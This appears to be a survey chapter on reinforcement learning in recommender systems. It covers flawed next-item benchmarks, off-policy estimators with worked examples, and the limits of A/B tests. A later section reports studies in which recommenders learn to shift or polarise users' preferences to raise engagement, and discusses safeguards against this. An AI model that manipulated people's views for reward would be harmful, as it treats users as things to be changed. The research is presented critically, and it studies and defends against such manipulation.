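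The table gives hit rates at 20 for the new splits. RC15 is the shopping log that the researchers call Yoochoose.

| Method | RetailRocket, additions to cart | RC15, purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Official GRU4Rec | 82.4% | 53.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, favouring recent events | 75.2% | 70.7% |
| Simple nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 80.7% |
| SASRec version from the SQN code | 72.5% | 47.4% |
| The same with Q-learning | 72.1% | 47.5% |
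| Recurrent network from the SQN code | 25.4% | 42.5% |
| The same with Q-learning | 33.1% | 44.4% |

On RetailRocket, the official GRU4Rec beat the best SQN model by about ten percentage points. On RC15 purchases, both nearest-neighbour methods beat GRU4Rec and SQN by a wide margin, although they use no neural network. Q-learning still helped the weak recurrent network. With SASRec, it barely changed the hit rate on RetailRocket but moved the correct item higher within the top 20. The mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second and so on, rose from 0.524 to 0.561.

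These scores also depend heavily on seemingly minor choices. The original SQN experiments set aside a tenth of the data to check progress during training and never trained the final model on it. With a time-ordered split, this leaves out the most recent sessions before the test. When Rajapakse and Jannach also left these data out, the hit rate of SASRec with Q-learning on RC15 clicks fell from 56.0% to 31.0%, but that of the recurrent network with Q-learning on RetailRocket purchases rose from 33.1% to 43.3%. These differences are larger than most of the gains papers attribute to reinforcement learning.

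Even a hit rate of 82.4% is weak evidence that the recommendations are valuable. If customers usually view a product just before adding it to the cart, a model can score well by predicting the product already on the screen. Recommending that product would not help the customer find anything new.

Together, the two studies show that better next-item scores don't mean a recommender has learned to plan. They also show that SQN's published gains came from improving weak models. But neither study tested whether reinforcement learning increases purchases or visits over time, and Labarca and colleagues say their results do not contradict such benefits. Neither study added Q-learning to the official GRU4Rec, so Q-learning might improve a strong model too. The doubts about the test also apply to Xiao and Wang's results for conservative methods on the same two shopping logs.

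### Estimating the reward of a policy that never ran

Off-policy evaluation comes closer to the right question, because it uses data collected by one policy to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn. The log records rewards only for the old system's choices, so every method has to estimate the missing rewards or reweight the recorded ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how evaluation of recommenders typically treats each recommendation as a separate decision, as a contextual bandit does. This is simpler than evaluating a sequence of recommendations.

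The direct method fits a model r̂(s, a) that predicts the reward of item a in state s, and uses it to score the new policy:

V_DM = average over logged states of Σ π(a | s) r̂(s, a)

where the sum runs over all items. Importance sampling uses the rewards in the log instead, and multiplies each by its importance weight, w = π(a | s)/β(a | s):

V_IS = average over the log of w × r

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method and uses the log to correct the model's errors:

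V_DR = V_DM + average over the log of w × [r − r̂(s, a)]

Suppose a log contains 100 recommendations to similar users. The old system showed a cookery video 80 times, with an average watch time of 5 minutes, and a travel video 20 times, with an average of 10 minutes. The new policy would show the cookery video 20% of the time and the travel video 80%. If these averages are accurate, its true average watch time is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 minutes.

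Suppose the reward model correctly predicts 5 minutes for the cookery video but predicts 7 minutes instead of 10 for the travel video. The direct method gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 minutes. Importance sampling gives the cookery video a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the travel video a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so its estimate is (80 × 0.25 × 5 + 20 × 4 × 10)/100 = 9 minutes. The doubly robust estimator adds the reward model's average weighted error to the direct estimate, which gives 6.6 + 20 × 4 × (10 − 7)/100 = 9 minutes.

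Engineers who have to estimate the old system's probabilities may get them wrong. The table shows what happens if they estimate that the old system showed the travel video only 8% of the time, which raises the video's weight to 10.

| | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reward model, correct probabilities | 6.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Correct reward model, poor probabilities | 9.0 | 20.9 | 9.0 |
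| Both poor | 6.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 |

The doubly robust estimator is so named because it needs only one of its two ingredients to be right, as in the first two rows. When both are wrong, it can do worse than the direct method, as it does here.

The doubly robust estimate is also less noisy than importance sampling, because large weights distort the estimate less when they multiply the reward model's errors instead of whole rewards. If the old system had happened to show the travel video 26 times instead of 20, with the same average viewing times, importance sampling with the correct probabilities would have given 11.3 minutes. The doubly robust estimate would have been 9.7 minutes, even with the poor reward model.

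The direct method fails when the new policy chooses items that the reward model predicts badly, which are often those the old system rarely showed. Its estimates vary little from one log to another, so they can look reliable even when they are wrong. Importance sampling fails when the weights are large or the log is small. The doubly robust estimator uses logged rewards to correct the reward model's predictions. The log has no rewards for items the old system never showed, so for those items the estimator relies entirely on the model.

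### Whole sessions

With several recommendations in a row, importance sampling has to correct for how each choice affects later states. The usual version weights each reward by the ratios for every choice up to that point:

V_IS = average over sessions of Σ γᵗ wₜ rₜ, with wₜ = ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₜ

where ρₜ is the ratio π(aₜ | sₜ)/β(aₜ | sₜ). It leaves out the ratios for later choices because they cannot affect a reward that has already arrived. This reduces the noise, but the weights for rewards late in a session can still be enormous. Bai and colleagues also point out that importance sampling usually needs a large log.

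The direct method needs a model of how users respond over a whole session. Engineers can let the new policy run in a simulator or train a network to estimate its value function. The doubly robust version combines such estimates with the log:

V_DR = average over sessions of { V̂(s₀) + Σ γᵗ wₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)] }

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the estimated value functions of the new policy, and V̂ is zero once the session has ended. The square bracket is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the value the model predicted for the recommendation. If the model predicts 20 minutes of viewing from the start of a session, but users watch for longer than predicted at the third step, the extra time raises the estimate.

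As in the one-step case, the estimate has no systematic error if either the old probabilities or the estimated values are correct. But over a session, small mistakes in the estimated probabilities compound from step to step, and errors in Q̂ can build up.

Even a sound estimator can mislead if the policy was trained on the same estimates. Deffayet and colleagues give the extreme case of a policy trained and evaluated with the same importance weights. The policy appears optimal whatever its true value, because training has already found the choices those weights favour. Holding out part of the log for evaluation guards against rewards that were high by chance, but not against an error in the estimated probabilities that affects both parts.

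Deffayet and colleagues suggest measuring how many of a policy's choices fall within the log's support and separately estimating its return on those choices. A policy that stays within the support and earns a high return there is a credible improvement, while one that leaves the support and does badly even within it is probably not worth a live test. These measures can't show whether a policy is better if it earns its reward from items the old system never showed.

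### Three estimates for one music recommender

A 2026 study by Matveev and colleagues shows how much the results of these methods can differ on real data. The researchers trained a REINFORCE policy on Yambda, a music log, and kept the log's last week for testing. The old system earned an average discounted reward of 0.586 per session that week. The researchers compared their policy with two supervised models, one trained on every recommended track and one only on tracks that listeners liked or played to the end. They also trained a version of REINFORCE without importance weights.

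| Model | Importance sampling | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-track prediction | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
| Training on positive feedback | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1.290 | 0.532 | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE with correction | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

The corrected REINFORCE policy ranks first under all three methods, but its lead over training on positive feedback is 10% with importance sampling, 2% with the doubly robust estimator and 0.2% with the direct method. The results have no margins of error, so the smallest lead could easily be due to chance.

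The importance-sampling estimates are all more than twice the reward the old system earned. This is implausible, especially for the model trained to predict the next track, which mostly imitates the old system and should earn about the same. Matveev and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the cap of 10 on the weights and to errors in the estimated probabilities. The errors are the more likely cause, because the cap cannot explain why the estimates are too high. The rewards are never negative, so reducing a weight can only lower the total.

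The direct method has the opposite problem. Taken at face value, its estimates imply that all four models would do worse than the old system. It relies on a model that predicts whether listeners will like a track and how much of it they will play. Listeners like only 1.13% of tracks, which makes likes hard to predict, yet one like earns ten times the reward for playing a track to the end.

The doubly robust estimates look the most believable. They put next-track prediction 3% above the old system and the corrected REINFORCE policy 8% above it. The researchers treat estimates close to the old system's reward as a sign of accuracy. That is reasonable evidence for the model that imitates the old system, but weaker evidence for the REINFORCE policy, because a much better policy should earn a different reward. The estimates also combine the same listener model and the same kind of estimated probabilities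 that produced the two less plausible columns, so they are not independent confirmation.

Next-item tests would have led to a different choice of policy. Among tracks that listeners liked or finished, the corrected REINFORCE policy ranked 31.7% in its top 100, compared with 33.0% for the policy trained on positive feedback and 32.2% for the one trained to predict the next track. Removing the importance weights made REINFORCE slightly better at retrieving the tracks that preceded the highest returns, but lowered all three estimates of its reward.

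### Planning and marking with the same model

Matveev and colleagues also tested whether planning at the moment of recommendation could help. For each choice, the system generated several possible sequences of up to eight tracks, used the listener model to predict each sequence's reward, and recommended the first track of the best one. The estimated reward rose for every policy as the system compared more sequences. With enough sequences, the model trained on positive feedback slightly overtook REINFORCE.

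The test is circular because the same listener model chose the sequences and estimated their reward. Suppose eight sequences are equally good, but the model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.14 too high on average. Scoring the chosen sequence with the same model repeats the error, so the test shows an average improvement of about 0.14 when there is none.

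The researchers acknowledge that the result is not independent evidence of better recommendations, but argue that it is still informative because the estimated reward could have stayed flat. However, that would have happened only if the model had predicted nearly the same reward for every sequence. The curve would rise if the predictions differed, even if those differences were mistaken. Using a second listener model, fitted to separate data, would make the test less circular, though both models would still share the log's biases.

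### Estimating the difference between two policies

A platform deciding whether to launch a new policy mainly needs to know whether it beats the current one. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate this difference directly. In the one-step case, the formula is

difference = average over the log of [π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)]/β(a | s) × r

where π₀ is the policy now in production. It can differ from β, because platforms sometimes collect data with a more random version of their usual system. Wherever the two policies would behave identically, the weight is zero and noise in the rewards has no effect.

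In the earlier example, suppose the production policy shows the travel video 75% of the time and the new policy would show it 80% of the time. The true difference is 0.05 × (10 − 5) = 0.25 minutes. The weight on the travel video is (0.8 − 0.75)/0.2 = 0.25 instead of 4. If the log contains 26 travel videos instead of 20, the estimated difference rises from 0.25 to 0.42 minutes but still has the right sign. The same six extra videos moved the importance-sampling estimate for the new policy alone by 2.3 minutes, more than nine times the true difference.

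This works when the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. The variance of the difference is

Var(new) + Var(production) − 2 Cov(new, production)

where the covariance measures how far the errors move together. If the policies choose very different items, the covariance can be too small to help. The method also still needs accurate probabilities for the old choices and a log that covers what both policies would show.

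### What live tests can miss

A/B tests avoid most of these problems because they measure real responses to the new system, but they can also mislead because they are usually short. A brief test would have missed much of Spotify's gain in podcast listening, as well as the harm from Pinterest's early penalty for short visits. People may also explore a changed feed because it is new, and a short test cannot show whether that interest will last.

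Long-term measures are also hard to change much, so effects on them can be too small to detect. Jeunen and Ustimenko ran two 14-day tests on a short-video platform. One policy trained on ordinary importance-sampling estimates with normalised weights, and the other trained on estimated differences from the production policy. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals, widened to account for checking several measures at once.

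| Measure | Ordinary estimates, 6.4 million users | Estimated differences, 14.8 million users |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward that the policy maximised | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.14% to +0.32% |
| Users who engaged | −0.12% to +0.12% | 0.00% to +0.19% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | −0.04% to +0.06% |

Both policies raised the reward they were trained to maximise, but neither had a detectable effect on retention, even with millions of users. The larger test could have missed a retention gain of 0.05%, which would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so narrowing the interval for the larger test from about ±0.05% to ±0.01% would take 25 times as many people, or about 370 million.

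When effects are small, the results that companies act on also tend to be exaggerated. Suppose a change truly raises retention by 0.05% and the test has a standard error of 0.05%. The result is significantly positive only if the estimate exceeds about 0.1%, which happens in roughly one test in six. Every significantly positive estimate is therefore at least about twice the true gain. A company that launches only the winners of many such tests will see less improvement than the estimates suggested. It can measure the gain more accurately by repeating the tests or keeping some users on the old system.

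The training data creates a further limitation, which also affected YouTube's tests. If 1% of users receive the new system and both systems learn from a shared log, about 99% of the new system's training data comes from the system it is being tested against. That share falls after launch, so the new system may then behave differently.

In the earlier ten-item example, the recommender that locked itself into item 5 would look better than the old system in an A/B test on 1% of users, earning 5 per recommendation instead of 4. The old system would keep showing all ten items to the other 99%, so the shared log would still contain evidence that item 10 is better. That evidence would stop arriving only after the new recommender replaced the old system.

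Training both systems on a shared log can also make the new one look worse than it is, either through symbiosis bias or because 1% of traffic provides too little feedback on the new system's recommendations. Training each system only on data from its own users avoids the shared log, but leaves the model in the smaller group with far less data. YouTube's exploration test avoided that imbalance, but only 5% of users received exploratory recommendations, so the test could not measure the effect of training a policy almost entirely on data from its own recommendations.

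## Whether optimising long-run engagement changes users

The live tests described so far measure how much people use a platform, and sometimes how varied their viewing is, but not whether their tastes or opinions change. This matters because a recommender can increase its reward either by getting better at finding what users like or by changing users so that they are easier to engage.

### Why a long horizon creates an incentive

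What people see affects what they later want, and some wants are easier to serve than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two possible reasons: a platform may have more content for some tastes, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. A policy trained on total future reward gets credit whenever an early recommendation makes later ones more successful, even if it does so by changing what the user wants. The reward counts only clicks or minutes, so a system that completely replaced a user's preferences would still score well if the user stayed engaged.

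Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts from a left-wing source and 10% of posts from a right-wing one. Showing them 30 left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. Now suppose that seeing six right-wing posts would annoy the user so much that they then clicked on 75% of left-wing posts. Showing those six first, followed by 24 left-wing posts, would earn an average of 0.6 + 24 × 0.75 = 18.6 clicks. A policy that maximises total clicks would therefore start with the right-wing posts, even though the user rarely clicks on them.

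Whether the six annoying posts are worth showing depends on the discount factor, γ. If the session had no fixed end, they would be worth showing only if γ were above about 0.88. At γ = 0, the policy would always show the left-wing source, because 40% is more than 10%.

### Learners that look one step ahead

A one-step learner isn't rewarded for later clicks, so its training doesn't directly favour changing users. It can still change them as a side effect. Showing people what they like today may strengthen that interest, and retraining then reinforces it, as in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues.

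Selecting among several one-step learners can also bring the incentive back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. They built very simple tests to find out when learners do act on a hidden incentive.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. Always cooperating is better in the long run, but a learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and ordinary policy-gradient learners did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had γ = 0, yet large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners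 that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied.

Q-learning with γ = 0 failed the test in three of five runs, even without this selection. When a learner usually repeats its last choice, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and scores 0, while most of its defection follows defection and scores −0.5. Cooperation can therefore look better, even though defection always scores half a point more in the current round.

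Platforms also select among learners when they run A/B tests for weeks and keep the version with the best retention. A ranking model that made its users easier to engage would have an advantage in these tests, even if it had learned only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

One study simulated a news recommender that learns to predict clicks. It assumed that showing users a type of article increases their interest in it, and that people who dislike the top article use the service less. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The user base typically narrowed to a single type of person within a few hundred steps, and selection sped this up. A platform can therefore raise its average engagement by losing the users who are hardest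 to please, even if no user's interests change.

### Simulated users who become easier to engage

The 40% user in the earlier example comes from Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), who simulated political recommendations in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. "User tampering" is their term for a recommender influencing users' opinions or interests to get more reward. They test for it by comparing the learned policy with the one that the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the learned policy exploits user tampering. This definition is broad enough to include a policy that introduces someone to jazz because they will come to love it.

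Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on field studies of polarisation but simplified it heavily.

For left-wing and right-wing users, Q-learning learned a strategy with three phases. Roughly the first quarter of the session was used to identify which side the user was on. The policy then showed mostly posts from the other side for the second quarter, and posts the user agreed with for the rest. It followed the same strategy with users who were not in the training set. The policy could not make the centrist user more responsive, so it just recommended centrist posts.

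Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that a crude alternative earned a similar reward by recommending at random for ten steps and then recommending only the source with the most clicks per post. They take this as a sign that safer policies can earn about as much reward. But about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarises users, and its score doesn't show what a policy could earn without polarising them.

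Carroll and colleagues compared a long-horizon policy with a one-step policy on simulated users whose preferences gradually move towards whatever they expect to find engaging. They scored the items each user chose separately against the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The last two scores fall if a policy leads users to choose things they would not otherwise have wanted.

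| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and shifted users the most. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The one-step policy shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalised policies, which were trained on the sum of all three scores, kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been. However, engagement under reinforcement learning fell by 30%, below that of the unpenalised one-step policy. The paper describes this loss of engagement as slight, which seems an understatement.

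All these results come from simulations that include a way to profit from changing users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change users. The studies show that standard algorithms can find such strategies where they exist, but not how often they exist with real users.

### Steering users on purpose

Some researchers treat changing preferences as the goal. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a policy to lead each user towards a target item that the platform has chosen, such as a title from a newly acquired jazz catalogue. In their illustration, a science-fiction fan gets *WALL-E*, then the animated comedy *Zootopia*, then the comedy *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. The reward is a weighted sum of the rise in the log of the target's predicted probability, the number of places the target climbs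 in the user's ranking, and the average chance that the user accepts the items along the way.

Ordinary policy-gradient training failed because each extra item added a little reward on average, so the policy soon gave everyone nearly the same path of ten items, the maximum length. ProRL subtracts the average reward per step, so that length alone no longer raises a path's reward. It also compares each step only with the same step in other paths for that user. With these changes, the average path on film data had about four items.

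The "users" are simulated by recommender models. SASRec, trained on logs, predicts whether a user would accept each item and how the path changes their interest in the target. Hou and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GRU4Rec, which was not used to train the policy. The table shows the typical factor by which the target's predicted probability rose, calculated from their results.

| Dataset | SASRec, used in training | GRU4Rec, not used in training |
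|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 17 | 12 |
| Steam games | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Amazon books | 20 | 5.8 |

They conclude that the policy learned general principles of guidance and did not exploit SASRec's errors. The film results support this reasonably well, but most of the effect on games disappeared with the second model. The two models also learned from the same kind of log, so they could make the same mistakes.

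A bigger problem is that a higher predicted chance of watching something doesn't necessarily mean the user's preferences have changed. If somebody watches *Zootopia*, SASRec raises its estimate that they will watch a comedy, partly because people who choose *Zootopia* already tend to like comedies. The higher estimate may therefore reflect a taste the user already had. ProRL has not been tested live, so it is unknown whether its paths would change anyone's preferences.

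Platforms could use this kind of guidance to widen people's interests or to sell them whatever has the highest margin. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) notes that most earlier work does not clearly specify how to choose the targets. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that guidance should match users' interests and ethical standards, but their reward contains no term for whether the user is better off. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) use similar tools for a different purpose in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*. A language model chooses which categories to show, avoiding those the user has seen too often, and a reinforcement learning policy then picks the items.

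### What a log can teach about influence

A policy may be able to learn how to change people from logged data alone. Carroll and colleagues fitted a model to 7,500 logged histories of simulated users, each ten steps long, and trained a policy entirely on that model. The policy then moved the original simulated users further from their initial preferences than a policy trained on those users directly, with a score of −1.24 compared with −0.08. The log came from a mixture of policies, so it showed how users responded to different treatment, and the researchers knew the rule users followed to choose items.

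Real logs are less informative. Suppose a tenth of users are taking up chess on their own, and the old system detects this and shows them chess videos. Next month, most of them watch chess and few other people do. A model fitted to the log may predict that chess videos create chess fans, even if the videos had no effect. A policy trained on that model would then choose videos for effects they don't have. A model can also miss real effects, because if the old system never showed long runs of angry political posts, its log has no evidence of how such runs affect people.

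Logs also record behaviour, not preferences. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose preferences never change but who adjust what they click on to train the algorithm. Someone who stops watching celebrity gossip may have lost interest in it, or may still enjoy it but want the algorithm to recommend less of it. Changes that take years are even harder to detect in a log that covers a few months, and the log stops recording people once they leave the platform.

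Randomised recommendations remove some of this doubt. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment with eight groups of about 1 million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. The experiment can show how exposure affects what people watch. To learn whether tastes had changed, Netflix would also have to give every group the same recommendations afterwards and see whether the differences in viewing lasted.

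Methods that keep a policy close to the log limit how much it can change users in a single round, but not the total change over many rounds, because each new policy produces the log that constrains the next.

### How much this matters in practice

Sceptics point out that deployed systems rarely optimise over long horizons. YouTube's 2019 system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, and OneRec's reward covers a single item. Training with such a horizon gives a policy no credit for changing users in a way that raises engagement next year. But the number of recommendations also matters. Somebody can watch a hundred short videos in an evening, more than enough for the strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans found. Kuaishou's retention system uses a discount factor of 0.95 between sessions, which gives it a longer effective horizon of about 20 sessions.

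The measured gains are also small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes YouTube's as "sub-percent movements" in watch time. This is fair evidence that reinforcement learning does not make people dramatically easier to engage, at least over the weeks that most tests last. It is weaker evidence about changes in what people watch, since a policy could replace one interest with another and leave total watch time almost the same.

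Preferences also change without recommenders, and people welcome some of the changes. Spotify's long-term score favours podcasts that become habits, and many listeners are presumably glad to have found them. Google's reward for variety increased visits by encouraging people to explore more topics. An incentive to influence users therefore need not lead to harm, but a reward based on usage cannot distinguish habits people value from ones they regret.

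Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who keeps following recommendations and can end up with an opinion between their original one and the one the system promotes. If they gradually use the service less, their opinion returns to where it began. Its follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), finds conditions under which people would prefer to ignore some recommendations even though they then see less content. Both results are mathematical and assume that people notice their opinions drifting.

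### Experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

Studies of real feeds give better evidence about people, though not about reinforcement learning. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about both sets.

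The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the user's political opponents (0.24). They also left users feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one time, so it cannot show lasting changes in attitudes.

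Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured effects on attitudes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

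Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. This helps explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. But only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who avoid the default may react differently from everyone else. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side.

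The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions in ways that persist after the feed is switched off. But neither it nor the Twitter audit isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because both compared a whole algorithmic feed with a chronological one. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of immediate engagement. To isolate the effect of long-horizon training, a platform would have to give two random groups the same system with different discount factors, then survey both groups about their interests and opinions. None of the live tests covered here did this.

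### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to shorten the horizon, which removes the direct incentive to change users. But it also gives up benefits such as Spotify's lasting podcast discoveries, and one-step systems can still cause drift. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive that selection creates by rotating learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news recommender.

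Carroll and colleagues' penalty lets a platform optimise over a long horizon, but the platform must estimate preferences it can't observe and decide which preference changes count as natural. They use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, although a random feed also influences people. In their simulation, the learned user model ranked the policies correctly but underestimated how much the unpenalised policy shifted users' preferences. Judged by users' initial preferences, that policy had an estimated score of 1.28 and a true score of −0.08. A platform relying on such estimates could approve a policy that changes users more than it expects.

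*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit, instead of a penalty, on how far and how fast a system may move a user's preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them. If someone would have divided their interest evenly between sport and news, the limit might allow a 60–40 split but not 80–20. This would restrain rapid manipulation, but it would also slow down someone who was happily discovering a new passion. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them the same, and is often preferable.

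Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding a policy according to a model of the user's original tastes, so that it gains no reward by changing those tastes. But the model would soon be out of date, and a user who became interested in politics on their own would still see very little of it. They instead suggest using reinforcement learning only to serve other parties, such as content creators, and representing the user with a one-step model. This would remove the direct incentive to change users' tastes, but a long-horizon policy that serves creators could still earn reward by influencing users.

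Another option is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting the tweets in their survey. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but no less towards opponents. Platforms also rarely have survey answers like these.

Changing what a feed promotes can also help, with a modest loss of engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other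 one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

People reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds, and their well-being did not measurably change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same changes on phones could have larger effects, both good and bad. The approach also requires somebody to decide which content deserves promotion. This choice is more visible than the choice of a discount factor, and users and regulators can debate it openly.
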